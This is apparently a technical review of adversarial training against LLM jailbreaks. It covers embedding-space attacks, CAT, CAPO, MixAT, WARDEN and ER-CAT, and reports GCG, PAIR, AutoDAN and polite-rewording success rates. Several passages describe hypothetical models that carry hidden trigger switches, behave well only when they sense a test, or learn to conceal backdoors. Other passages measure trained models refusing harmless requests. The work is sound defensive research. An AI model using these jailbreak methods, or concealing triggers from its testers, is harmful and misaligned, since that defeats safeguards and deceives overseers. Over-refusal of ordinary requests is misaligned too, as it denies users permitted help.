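The list is shortest after the last layer, where the next token's probabilities depend on a single vector, the final activation at the current position, however long the prompt was. But Jermyn's Surgeon always wins there, because a vector that gives "kill" the highest score produces "kill". The only weights left to retrain are those of the unembedding matrix, which the model needs for every other sentence.

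### Why a small region misses most rewritten prompts

Containment fails first for attacks that change the length of the input. In a model with 4,096 numbers in each embedding, such as Llama 2 7B, a harmful request of 20 tokens enters as a table of 20 rows and 4,096 columns, or 81,920 numbers. A typical perturbation set is a ball containing every table within a distance $\varepsilon$ of this one, all of which have 20 rows. If an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to the request, the model receives 40 rows. This input is outside the ball for every value of $\varepsilon$, because shifting the existing rows cannot add new ones. Conversations over several turns and most rewritten prompts are outside the ball for the same reason.

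A developer can get around this by adding 20 placeholder tokens to the request during training and letting the attacker shift their embeddings, so that the set includes inputs of the right length. But the set contains every 20-token suffix only if each placeholder's embedding can move far enough to reach that of any other token in the vocabulary, and the region is then no longer small.

Distance causes a similar problem for prompts of equal length. Suppose two token embeddings have the same length $r$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. The distance between them is

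$$d=r\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

so a ball of radius $\varepsilon=\rho r$ around one token contains the other only if $c\ge 1-\rho^2/2$. A radius of a tenth of the embedding's length requires a cosine of at least 0.995, which means that the two vectors are nearly identical. A radius of half the length still requires 0.875.

If 32,000 embeddings of equal length pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. Even a token's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.065, which would put it 1.37 embedding lengths away. Learned embeddings aren't random, and variants of one word tend to lie closer together than this. But a ball whose radius is a small fraction of the embedding length may still contain no token other than the one at its centre, and therefore no text prompt other than the original.

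Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, describe a more crowded space, in which most of Llama 2's token embeddings cluster near their average. They inferred this from a plot of the average, whose 4,096 numbers are all close to zero. That doesn't show clustering, because the 32,000 random vectors in the example above also have an average close to zero, with a length of about $0.006r$, yet each of them lies about $r$ away from it. To find out what a ball contains, a developer has to measure the distance from each token to its nearest neighbours in the particular model.

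It is harder to tell which texts a perturbation ball covers when it surrounds a hidden activation. At the embedding layer, each position has only one reachable vector per token in the vocabulary. After a few layers, the activation at the tenth position depends on all ten tokens, and there are about $10^{45}$ ten-token texts that could each produce a different activation. A ball around a hidden activation may well include the activations of other texts, but there is no practical way to list them. Casper and colleagues found it difficult to interpret the size of a latent perturbation or to choose it on principle. Scaling the distance to each neuron's usual range made no clear difference to their results.

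### What a failed search establishes

Even if the region contained the right prompts, someone would have to show that no state in it leads to failure. Gradient search can't show this, because it gives only a lower bound on the worst loss.

Hubinger's post includes a calculation that shows how slowly confidence grows from successful trials alone. Suppose a model has some fixed, unknown probability of behaving acceptably at each step, and that before testing, every value of this probability seems equally likely. After $m$ acceptable steps in a row, the probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ steps is

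$$1-\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}=\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million successes, the chance of a failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 steps and about 50% in the next million. The starting assumption is cautious, and Hubinger hoped that real failures would be rarer than it implies. The formula also applies only if the later steps resemble the tested ones. They may not if an attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure, or if the model can recognise a test.

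The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test. Such a model will sometimes misclassify a test as real use, but perhaps so rarely that adversarial training never finds an input that triggers the bad behaviour. The paper proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour directly, which could reveal a danger that a search had missed, because the probability would be higher than in a harmless model even if both were tiny. But an estimate of how often failures occur wouldn't establish the third premise, which requires that there be none.

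### What happens when the region grows

A developer could respond to the containment problem by enlarging the region until it includes every prompt of concern, but the region would then also include an enormous number of states that no text can produce. Casper and colleagues point out that a layer's possible outputs usually don't fill the space of vectors that the next layer can accept.

In every model that researchers have attacked hard enough, some internal states that no prompt can reach lead to failure. The embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues, which made Llama 2 7B Chat start agreeing to every request in their test set, doesn't limit how far the attacker can move the embedding vectors. The attacker can adjust every vector in the prompt or only those of a fixed set of tokens. The search uses only the sign of each gradient component. Using the full gradient also worked but took about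 ten times as many steps. The answers weren't always useful, since the model sometimes repeated one harmful phrase. A later embedding attack succeeded on every request even against circuit breakers, which developers had trained to withstand attacks on their internal states.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control such an attacker has. The attacker picks an exact sequence of tokens and searches for activations that make the model produce it. The longest sequence the attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of positions under attack:

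$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

Here $a$ is the number of token positions whose activations the attacker controls, $t_{\max}$ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate, and $\kappa$ is a constant for each model. Attacks on a single position dictated up to about 100 tokens, and some attacks on more positions dictated up to 1,000.

Fort also expressed the result in bits, finding that the attacker needed 16 to 25 bits of control over the input to control each bit of output, in models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 100. The ratio was similar for attacks through text, so activations are easier to attack mainly because they hold more bits.

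A hypothetical model shows the size of the difference. Let each activation consist of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, and let the vocabulary have 50,000 tokens. One activation holds 32,768 bits, and one token holds about 15.6. At 20 bits of input per bit of output, the activation at one position can dictate

$$\frac{32{,}768}{20\times15.6}\approx105$$

tokens, whereas an attacker who can only type needs about 20 tokens of input to dictate one token of output.

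This much control makes it doubtful that any useful model could satisfy the third premise on an unrestricted region. It also makes a successful attack harder to interpret, because an attacker who can force 100 chosen tokens by changing one activation may have supplied the harmful words. The model might never produce them in response to text. An attack that forces only a short agreeing phrase and then lets the model continue by itself gives better evidence of what the model knows.

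Hubinger's weighting would give unreachable states no weight, since they have probability zero in use. The inner maximisation of adversarial training has no such weights and selects the most damaging state in the region whether or not any text leads there, so the model may train partly on failures that could never occur. Casper and colleagues reduced this risk by clipping each changed activation to the range of values that neurons had taken on the same batch of unaltered data. Clipping rules out extreme values, but it can still allow combinations of ordinary values that no text produces.

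### Turning vectors back into tokens

One way to test whether an attack on vectors also works as text is to round its result. After the search, the attacker replaces each optimised vector with the nearest token embedding and gives the model the corresponding tokens as an ordinary prompt. Chacko and colleagues did this on five open models with 20-token suffixes and 200 harmful requests from four benchmarks. They counted a success only when two automated judges both rated the answer harmful, and the rates below use the more lenient of their two thresholds.

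Chacko and colleagues started from a later version of the embedding attack from Schwinn's group. Its suffixes rarely worked after being rounded to real tokens, so the researchers added a penalty that pulls each vector towards the average token embedding during the search. This makes the search end closer to real tokens.

| Model | Embedding attack after rounding | With the penalty, after rounding | GCG |
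|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6% | 38% | 13.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 19% | 63% | 25.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 19.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| MPT 7B | 20.5% | 52% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 67% | 49.5% |

GCG searches over whole tokens from the start, so it needs no rounding. However, each method had only 250 steps, which is few for GCG. Two other attacks also had 250 steps. One, which optimises weighted mixtures of tokens before converting them to single tokens, succeeded on 8.5% to 46% of requests, depending on the model. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on 25.5% to 66%.

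The penalty explains only part of the improvement. Chacko and colleagues also changed the optimiser, limited the size of the gradients and varied the step size. With these changes but no penalty, the success rate on Llama 2 was 33%, against 6% for the older attack. On Vicuna the same changes barely helped, with a success rate of 19.5%, and the penalty produced nearly all of the improvement.

The low rates in the first column suggest that most of the harmful vectors found by an unrestricted search have no working text nearby. The second column shows that some do, and that a search can be steered towards them. Rounded suffixes made on Llama 2 also worked on other models, succeeding on 38.5% of requests against Mistral and 24.5% against Vicuna. Optimised vectors can't be transferred between models because each model has its own embedding table. The weaknesses that attackers find in the space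 of vectors therefore partly overlap with the weaknesses to text, and the extent of the overlap depends on how the search is run.

### Failures whose triggers nobody knows

The best reason to attack internal states despite these problems is that text can trigger some failures that no search through text can find. Jermyn's switch is an example. A prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048 would turn it on, but nobody can write that prompt today, so no list of known jailbreaks would include it and no search over tokens would find it. An attack on hidden activations might reach the same state, because it can start from a harmless prompt and change the switch directly.

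Whether the attack would succeed depends on how the developer limits it. In the discussion below Jermyn's post, one reader objected that capping the change to each activation might protect the switch. Suppose a unit is normally 0 but is 10 when the factors are present, and the model misbehaves when it is above 5. If no activation may change by more than 1, the attacker can't flip the switch at that layer. The attacker can instead try to change many units in earlier layers that feed into it. If there are 20 such units, each with a weight of 0.5, changing each by 1 adds 10 and turns the switch on. But if the earlier layers check the factorisation, finding the right combination of small changes might be as hard as factoring the number.

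The reader suggested limiting the total size of the attacker's changes, whether the attacker makes one large change or many small ones. A total limit of 6 would allow the attacker to flip this switch directly, but not to make 20 changes of 1 in the earlier layers. Each kind of limit therefore allows attacks that the other excludes, and the developer has to choose one without knowing how a hidden failure is built.

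Another reader asked why this training wouldn't push the model to hide its switch better. Jermyn agreed that the pressure exists but hoped that the model would find real robustness easier to learn than concealment. Jermyn also thought that the method can't fix a model that has already learned to deceive robustly, so it should start early in training. Casper and colleagues planted secret triggers in networks and then trained the networks on data without the triggers. Latent adversarial training usually weakened the triggers' effect but sometimes strengthened it.

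### Transfer to text as generalisation

No perturbation set in use satisfies all three premises. Small sets leave out nearly every rewritten prompt, and sets large enough to include them also contain states where the model fails. If a model trained this way resists a text jailbreak, the deduction can't explain why. The training must have generalised, so that adjusting the weights for the perturbed states also improved the model's behaviour at states outside the set.

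Casper and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A model can receive many different inputs, but its hidden activations represent them in a more compressed and abstract form, and differently worded requests may rely on the same internal features. Suppose a model refuses when some combination of activations signals that a request is harmful, and an adversarial suffix works by weakening this signal. An internal attack would probably weaken it too. Training would then teach the model to refuse even when the signal is weaker, which would help against the suffix even though the suffix's states were never in the region.

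The same explanation implies that this training might not stop a jailbreak that leaves the signal intact and gets its answer another way, such as through a series of innocent questions. Training against one type of attack can also make a model more vulnerable to others, as happened with most versions of an image classifier that Casper and colleagues trained on small changes to its pixels. They didn't test any model against jailbreaks.

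## Training on perturbed token embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a model against perturbations of its input token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to test whether this training would also make the model resist attacks written in text. The perturbations are so small that they reach practically no other prompt's embeddings, so any resistance to text attacks has to come from generalisation.

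### One training step of CAT

Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a reply $\hat y$ that starts to comply with it, and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The model looks up the embeddings of the request's $n$ tokens, and the attacker adds a separate shift $\delta_i$ to each one. The perturbation set is

$$T(x)=\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n):\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every token } i\}$$

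The radius $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues report 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B (a chat model built on Mistral), and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma 2B and Phi-3 Mini, but their list of settings has 0.3 for CAT on Gemma and Phi-3. Even at 0.3, another embedding of the same length is inside the ball around a token only if the cosine between the two is at least 0.955.

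The attacker tries to make the harmful reply more likely and takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

$x+\delta$ stands for the request's embeddings with the shifts added. The sign function discards the size of each gradient component, so every number in every embedding moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. A CAT attacker aims at one particular wrong answer, as GCG does, whereas an attacker in image classification usually only pushes the network away from the right label.

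The developer then updates the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The terms are, in order, the toward, away and utility losses that R2D2 also uses. There are seven harmless conversations $(x_u,y_u)$ for every harmful request. Since the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, the away loss can keep falling long after the harmful reply is very unlikely. In early trials, this loss dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold for the toward and away losses, below which each has only a thousandth of its normal effect.

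### CAPO, the preference-learning variant

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) does without the harmless conversations. It adapts identity preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. The preferred answer here is the refusal. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's original weights, and define

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

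The first term is the log odds of refusing rather than complying, for the current model under attack. The second is the same quantity for the original model without an attack. Training minimises

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the value used for Gemma, the target for $h$ is 2. The attacked model's preference for the refusal should then be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original model's preference without an attack. Because the penalty is squared, it also grows when $h$ exceeds the target, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything. Training became unstable when the researchers also attacked the original model.

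### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the trained models with GCG, PAIR and the genetic algorithm AutoDAN on 40 HarmBench requests, and judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier. Their results label the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but their discussion and settings label it CAT. The table of attack success rates below lists it as CAT.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
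|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
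| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Training on shifted embeddings clearly helped against suffixes, which lie outside the perturbation set because they add tokens. It helped much less reliably against PAIR's rewritten requests. PAIR succeeded as often against Phi-3 after CAT as before it, and still succeeded against Mistral on more than three quarters of requests. With 40 requests, each success changes the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points, and even zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

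CAT also did well against two other attacks. One fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliant answers before making the request. Before training, it succeeded on 100% of requests against Mistral and 85% against Phi-3. CAT reduced both rates to zero, but the attack still succeeded on 17.5% of requests against Phi-3 trained with CAPO. The other, the "simple adaptive attack", fell from a 100% success rate on Phi-3 to zero with both CAT and CAPO. Although this attack is called adaptive, the researchers ran it with its published commands and didn't tune it to their defence.

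The comparison with R2D2 is less consistent. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) retested the published Zephyr models on 40 HarmBench requests, excluding those about copyrighted text. PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2, which reverses the order in the table. The original paper also gives two figures for PAIR against R2D2, 60% in the table and 40% in the text. These results don't establish which of the two models resists PAIR better.

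The trained models lost some performance on standard tests but remained useful. Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 54.3% to 50.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.7 to 5.8. To look for excessive refusals, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the commanding style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story". R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them and Phi-3 trained with CAT answered 65%, while the other trained models answered at least 90%. Standard knowledge tests can miss this problem because they usually omit chat formatting. When the researchers put 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the trained Zephyr model refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308.

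### What the attacks contribute

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether practice in refusing could produce these gains without attacks by training Gemma and Phi-3 in the same way as CAPO but on unshifted embeddings. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a difference of one request in each case, so the gains depend on the shifts. Training on random shifts of the same size would test whether an attack has to choose them, which this experiment did not.

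Protection against text attacks doesn't appear to depend on how closely the inner maximisation approaches the true worst case. In another experiment, the training attack took one large step instead of ten small ones, which normally gives a poor estimate of the worst point in the ball. GCG's success rate on Gemma still fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after the usual ten-step training. The difference of four requests is too small to show that one step is better.

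Recomputing the attacks as the model changes does help. Dékány and colleagues tested a version of their method in which they computed all the attacks in advance on the original Llama 3 8B. With this version, at least one text attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, compared with 25% when they recomputed the attacks during training.

Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked the embeddings of the finished models. The trained models resisted attacks within the training radius better than the originals did, but attacks with no limit on the size of the shifts broke every model. CAT therefore makes models safer inside the ball, as measured by a search, but leaves failures outside it. One would expect these results if point coverage had spread to nearby points.

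Training with embedding attacks doesn't always work better than training on text. *SecPO* (2026) describes an experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing for someone else. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on fixed text examples and compared this with six versions that added ten trainable embeddings to each example. These started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". Injections succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on fixed text, and between 2.2% and 7.0% after training with embedding attacks.

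### How much computation CAT saves

A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass computes gradients. CAT needs ten of each to attack one request. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes for R2D2 to update one suffix, about 128 times CAT's total of 20. For a complete training run, they count 165.6 million passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The paper's headline 299-fold reduction is for CAPO. The reduction for CAT, calculated from the same counts, is about 700-fold.

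These ratios overstate the practical saving. The count for R2D2 assumes 32 attack prompts per update, but Mazeika and colleagues describe using eight. Xhonneux and colleagues also timed a single R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on one A100 processor, compared with 3.2 seconds for CAT. At that speed, 2,000 updates would take 871 hours, but the actual R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with CAT in 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100s, or about 13 processor-hours. They put the cost at \$20, compared with \$192 for R2D2. This tenfold saving still makes adversarial training affordable for small research groups.

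### A correlation from four models

As further evidence that embedding attacks can stand in for text attacks, Xhonneux and colleagues report that a model's loss under continuous attack correlates with its loss under GCG ($r=0.99$, $p=0.0075$). They conclude that models robust to continuous attacks in training are also robust to text attacks in use.

The two numbers reveal how many models the researchers compared. For a sample of exactly four, the usual two-sided test gives

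$$p=1-|r|$$

so $p=0.0075$ corresponds to $r=0.9925$, which rounds to 0.99. Three models with $r=0.99$ would give a $p$-value of about 0.09, and five would give about 0.001. The correlation therefore rests on four models, all of them versions of Gemma 2B trained with CAPO under different settings.

Even a perfect correlation among these four would be weak evidence about other models or attacks. The training settings ranged from too weak to have much effect to so strong that the model became useless. A model that refuses everything resists both attacks, and a model that adversarial training barely changed resists neither, so a few such models would produce a strong correlation even if embedding attacks and GCG exploited different weaknesses.

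Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*. They attacked 33 open models with six text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They then checked how well three low-compute tests predicted which models the attacks would succeed against most often. The tests were an embedding attack, a prefilled reply (in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer) and a direct harmful request. Across model families, the direct request gave the best ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two reached 0.90 and 0.79.

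Embedding attacks predicted the size of the success rate of text attacks better than asking directly did, and they needed fewer requests to give a usable ranking. They also took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 1,731 for the full set of text attacks. But if asking directly ranks models equally well, the correlation between embedding and text attacks may mostly reflect how strongly each model tends to refuse. It is poor evidence that a model has the same weaknesses in embedding space as it does to text.

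### Asking politely

While chatting with their own models and R2D2, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the models refused a request phrased as a command but answered it when it began with "Could you please". This happened with both harmful and harmless requests. R2D2, for instance, refused to tell a story when ordered to but told one when asked politely.

Almost all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing commands in general. The embedding attacks can't correct this, because a polite version of a request has extra tokens and falls outside every perturbation ball.

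To measure the problem, the researchers rewrote the 40 test requests politely. Before training, the polite versions drew harmful answers from Mistral on 42.5% of requests, Phi-3 on 25%, Zephyr on 52.5% and Gemma on 5%. After CAT, the rates were 15%, 10%, 0% and 0%, respectively. With CAPO, Phi-3's rate fell to zero but Gemma's rose from 5% to 10%. CAT gave considerable protection against polite wording, which was absent from its training. On Mistral, however, polite requests still worked almost as often as GCG, which succeeded on 17.5% after hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. The true rates may be higher, because the classifier marked several harmful answers as safe.

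*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) attributes similar failures, such as those on requests reworded in the past tense, to training data that covers too little of natural language.

### MixAT: moving the centre of the ball

Dékány and colleagues respond to this weakness by putting balls around other wordings of each request. In their method, MixAT, a language model first rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. An attack of the CAT type then shifts the embeddings of the rewritten version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten requests, the perturbation set is

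$$\{x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

The attacker starts from a rewritten request in half of the training batches and from the plain request in the other half. Rewritten requests can have any length, so the balls around them include inputs that no shift of the original request's embeddings could produce.

The researchers tested this against several alternatives on Zephyr 7B. The persuasion and PAIR columns below show results for rewriting attacks. Persuasion uses the same kind of rewriting as the training. "Any attack" is the share of the 40 requests for which at least one attack in the researchers' full set succeeded. The last column shows how many requests the model answered out of 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal.

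| Training | Persuasion | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten text only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewritten text and CAT, separately | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
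| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT alone left the model vulnerable to rewritten requests, and training on rewritten text alone left it vulnerable to GCG. Alternating between the two removed most of both weaknesses. Also shifting the embeddings of the rewritten requests helped a little more, although the difference between 22.5% and 15% is only three requests.

The "any attack" column is the most informative about coverage, because real attackers can try several methods and need only one to work. CAT did poorly by this measure on every model. After CAT, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests to Llama 3 8B, compared with 90% before training, and on 92.5% of requests to Qwen2.5 14B. With MixAT, the rates were 25% and 15% on those two models, and 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B.

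MixAT's perturbation balls still cover only the neighbourhoods of the prompts used in training. On Llama 3, the suffix attack GCG succeeded more often against MixAT (22.5%) than against CAT (7.5%), even though MixAT protects better against rewritten prompts. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples reduced the rate to 2.5%. This familiar remedy of adding another attack to the training increased the training time on one H200 processor from about 1 hour 40 minutes to nearly 13 hours.

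MixAT also made the models answer far fewer harmless requests. Llama 3 answered 98% of the harmless XSTest requests before MixAT training but only 40% afterward, and the two Qwen models answered 40% and 47% after training. Some of the robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

### WARDEN: giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attacks of CAT, CAPO or MixAT and change how training combines the results. These methods average the loss over all the attacked requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly may have little influence. The new method, WARDEN, replaces the average over $B$ losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$ with

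$$\tau\,\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

apart from a term that doesn't involve the losses. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the hard cases. Suppose that three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5. An ordinary average gives each one a quarter of the weight. With $\tau=10$ the hard request gets 33%, and with $\tau=1$ it gets 95%. In the version that usually worked best with CAPO, the software calculates a suitable $\tau$ for each batch. In another, $\tau$ changes gradually during training.

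The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the training examples within a set limit. The worst case is therefore a mixture of requests already in the training data. WARDEN doesn't enlarge the set of shifts the attacker may use.

Zhang and colleagues averaged success rates over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, again on 40 HarmBench requests. On Mistral 7B, adding WARDEN to CAT lowered the average from 10% to 5.6%, and adding it to CAPO lowered the average from 44.1% to 20.6%. Most of the improvement over CAT was on GCG, whose success rate fell from 32.5% to 17.5%. With MixAT on Zephyr, the average was already low and fell from 1.25% to zero.

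Some of the largest gains in robustness came with many more refusals of harmless requests. Adding WARDEN to CAPO on Zephyr lowered the average attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version on Llama 3 stopped every attack in the test but answered only 65% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for CAT without WARDEN. The main results omit PAIR and persuasive rewriting, which are among the attacks that most often defeat CAT. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples from the training data does not guarantee protection against substantially different attacks.

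### A theorem about a simpler model

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) tries to explain mathematically why training on shifted embeddings helps against attacks on the input. It studies a one-layer transformer with linear attention (attention without the softmax) that solves regression problems instead of writing text. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples, pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. The vector $w$ is different for each prompt and hidden from the model, which must use the examples to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$.

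An embedding matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$. During training, the attacker may shift each of these embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$, as in CAT. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ of the original inputs $x_i$ by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the average squared error under the worst such attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

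The singular values $\sigma_i(W)$ measure how much $W$ stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest of them. If $W$ is fixed, a larger training radius $\varepsilon$ makes the first term smaller. Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why CAT protects language models against jailbreaks.

The theorem avoids the containment problem, however. In this model, an input change of length $\rho$ changes the embedding by at most $\rho\,\sigma_{\max}(W)$, where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$, so a large enough ball contains the effect of every allowed attack. The attacker also alters existing examples without adding new ones, so the prompt's length stays the same, whereas a real suffix makes the prompt longer.

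The bound also concerns an average over randomly drawn problems, so it allows large errors on some of them. Its $O(1)$ term does not vanish as the radius grows, and the notation hides the constants, so the bound gives no number for the risk. Since it is an upper bound, it could fall while the true risk stays the same. The proof makes further assumptions, such as a special starting point for the weights, an embedding no larger than the input, and a simplified training loss that is never lower than the real one.

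A case with one-dimensional inputs shows what a larger radius does in this model. Let the inputs have variance 1 and let the prompt contain many examples. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model then reduces to

$$\text{prediction}\approx\frac{W^2}{W^2+\varepsilon^2}\times\text{correct answer}$$

when nobody attacks the prompt. With $W=1$, the model predicts half of the correct answer at $\varepsilon=1$ and a tenth at $\varepsilon=3$. The effect of an attack on the prediction shrinks by the same factor. As the radius grows, the model approaches one that always answers zero, which no attack can influence and which is useless. The $O(1)$ term leaves room for the error of such a model. In this simple setting, then, a larger radius brings robustness by making the model respond less to its input.

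The formula also shows why it matters that training can change $W$. If $W$ grows from 1 to 30 while $\varepsilon$ stays at 3, the factor rises from 0.1 to 0.99, and the protection is almost gone. Training even favours this change. With the other weights at their best values, the simplified training loss in this example is

$$2-\frac{2W^2}{W^2+\varepsilon^2}$$

which falls as $W$ grows. The theorem relates the risk to the radius for a given trained matrix, but it doesn't show that training with a larger radius ends with a matrix for which the bound is lower.

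Experiments on real models haven't settled the effect of the radius. Fu and Wang kept it at 0.05 in all their runs. Xhonneux and colleagues varied it on Gemma and state that larger values made the model more robust and less useful, but in their appendix they describe the same plot as showing the opposite trend. Hu and colleagues set no maximum radius for their CAT runs and limited the attack only by the number of steps.

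### ER-CAT and the cost in usefulness

The bound is lower when the largest singular values of the embedding matrix aren't too large and the smallest aren't too small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss for the spread of the singular values:

$$\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i(W)-\bar\sigma(W)\big)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma(W)$ is their average and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the method embedding-regularised CAT, or ER-CAT. It added between about 90 and 200 seconds to training runs of 6 to 16 minutes.

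They tested six models on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, trying each attack prompt five times. To measure usefulness, they had another language model judge whether each model's answers to ordinary instructions were better than those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means the two models were judged equally good.

| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
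|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

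The results for CAT confirm that the protection extends to text attacks. PAIR's success rate fell on all six models too, including from 56% to 12.2% on Mistral. But CAT also made every model less useful, some of them drastically. Mistral beat Davinci003 in 91% of comparisons before CAT and in only 16% afterwards. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured a drop of less than four points on knowledge tests with an earlier version of Mistral. The two groups used different training settings, but multiple-choice tests can also miss a decline in the quality of written answers.

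ER-CAT improved this trade-off on some models. Vicuna recovered most of its usefulness, but GCG's success rate rose by about four points and PAIR's rose from 7.8% to 16%. On Llama 2, both attacks became less successful and the win rate hardly changed. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT lowered the win rate by another 16 points, and the BEAST suffix attack succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% against CAT.

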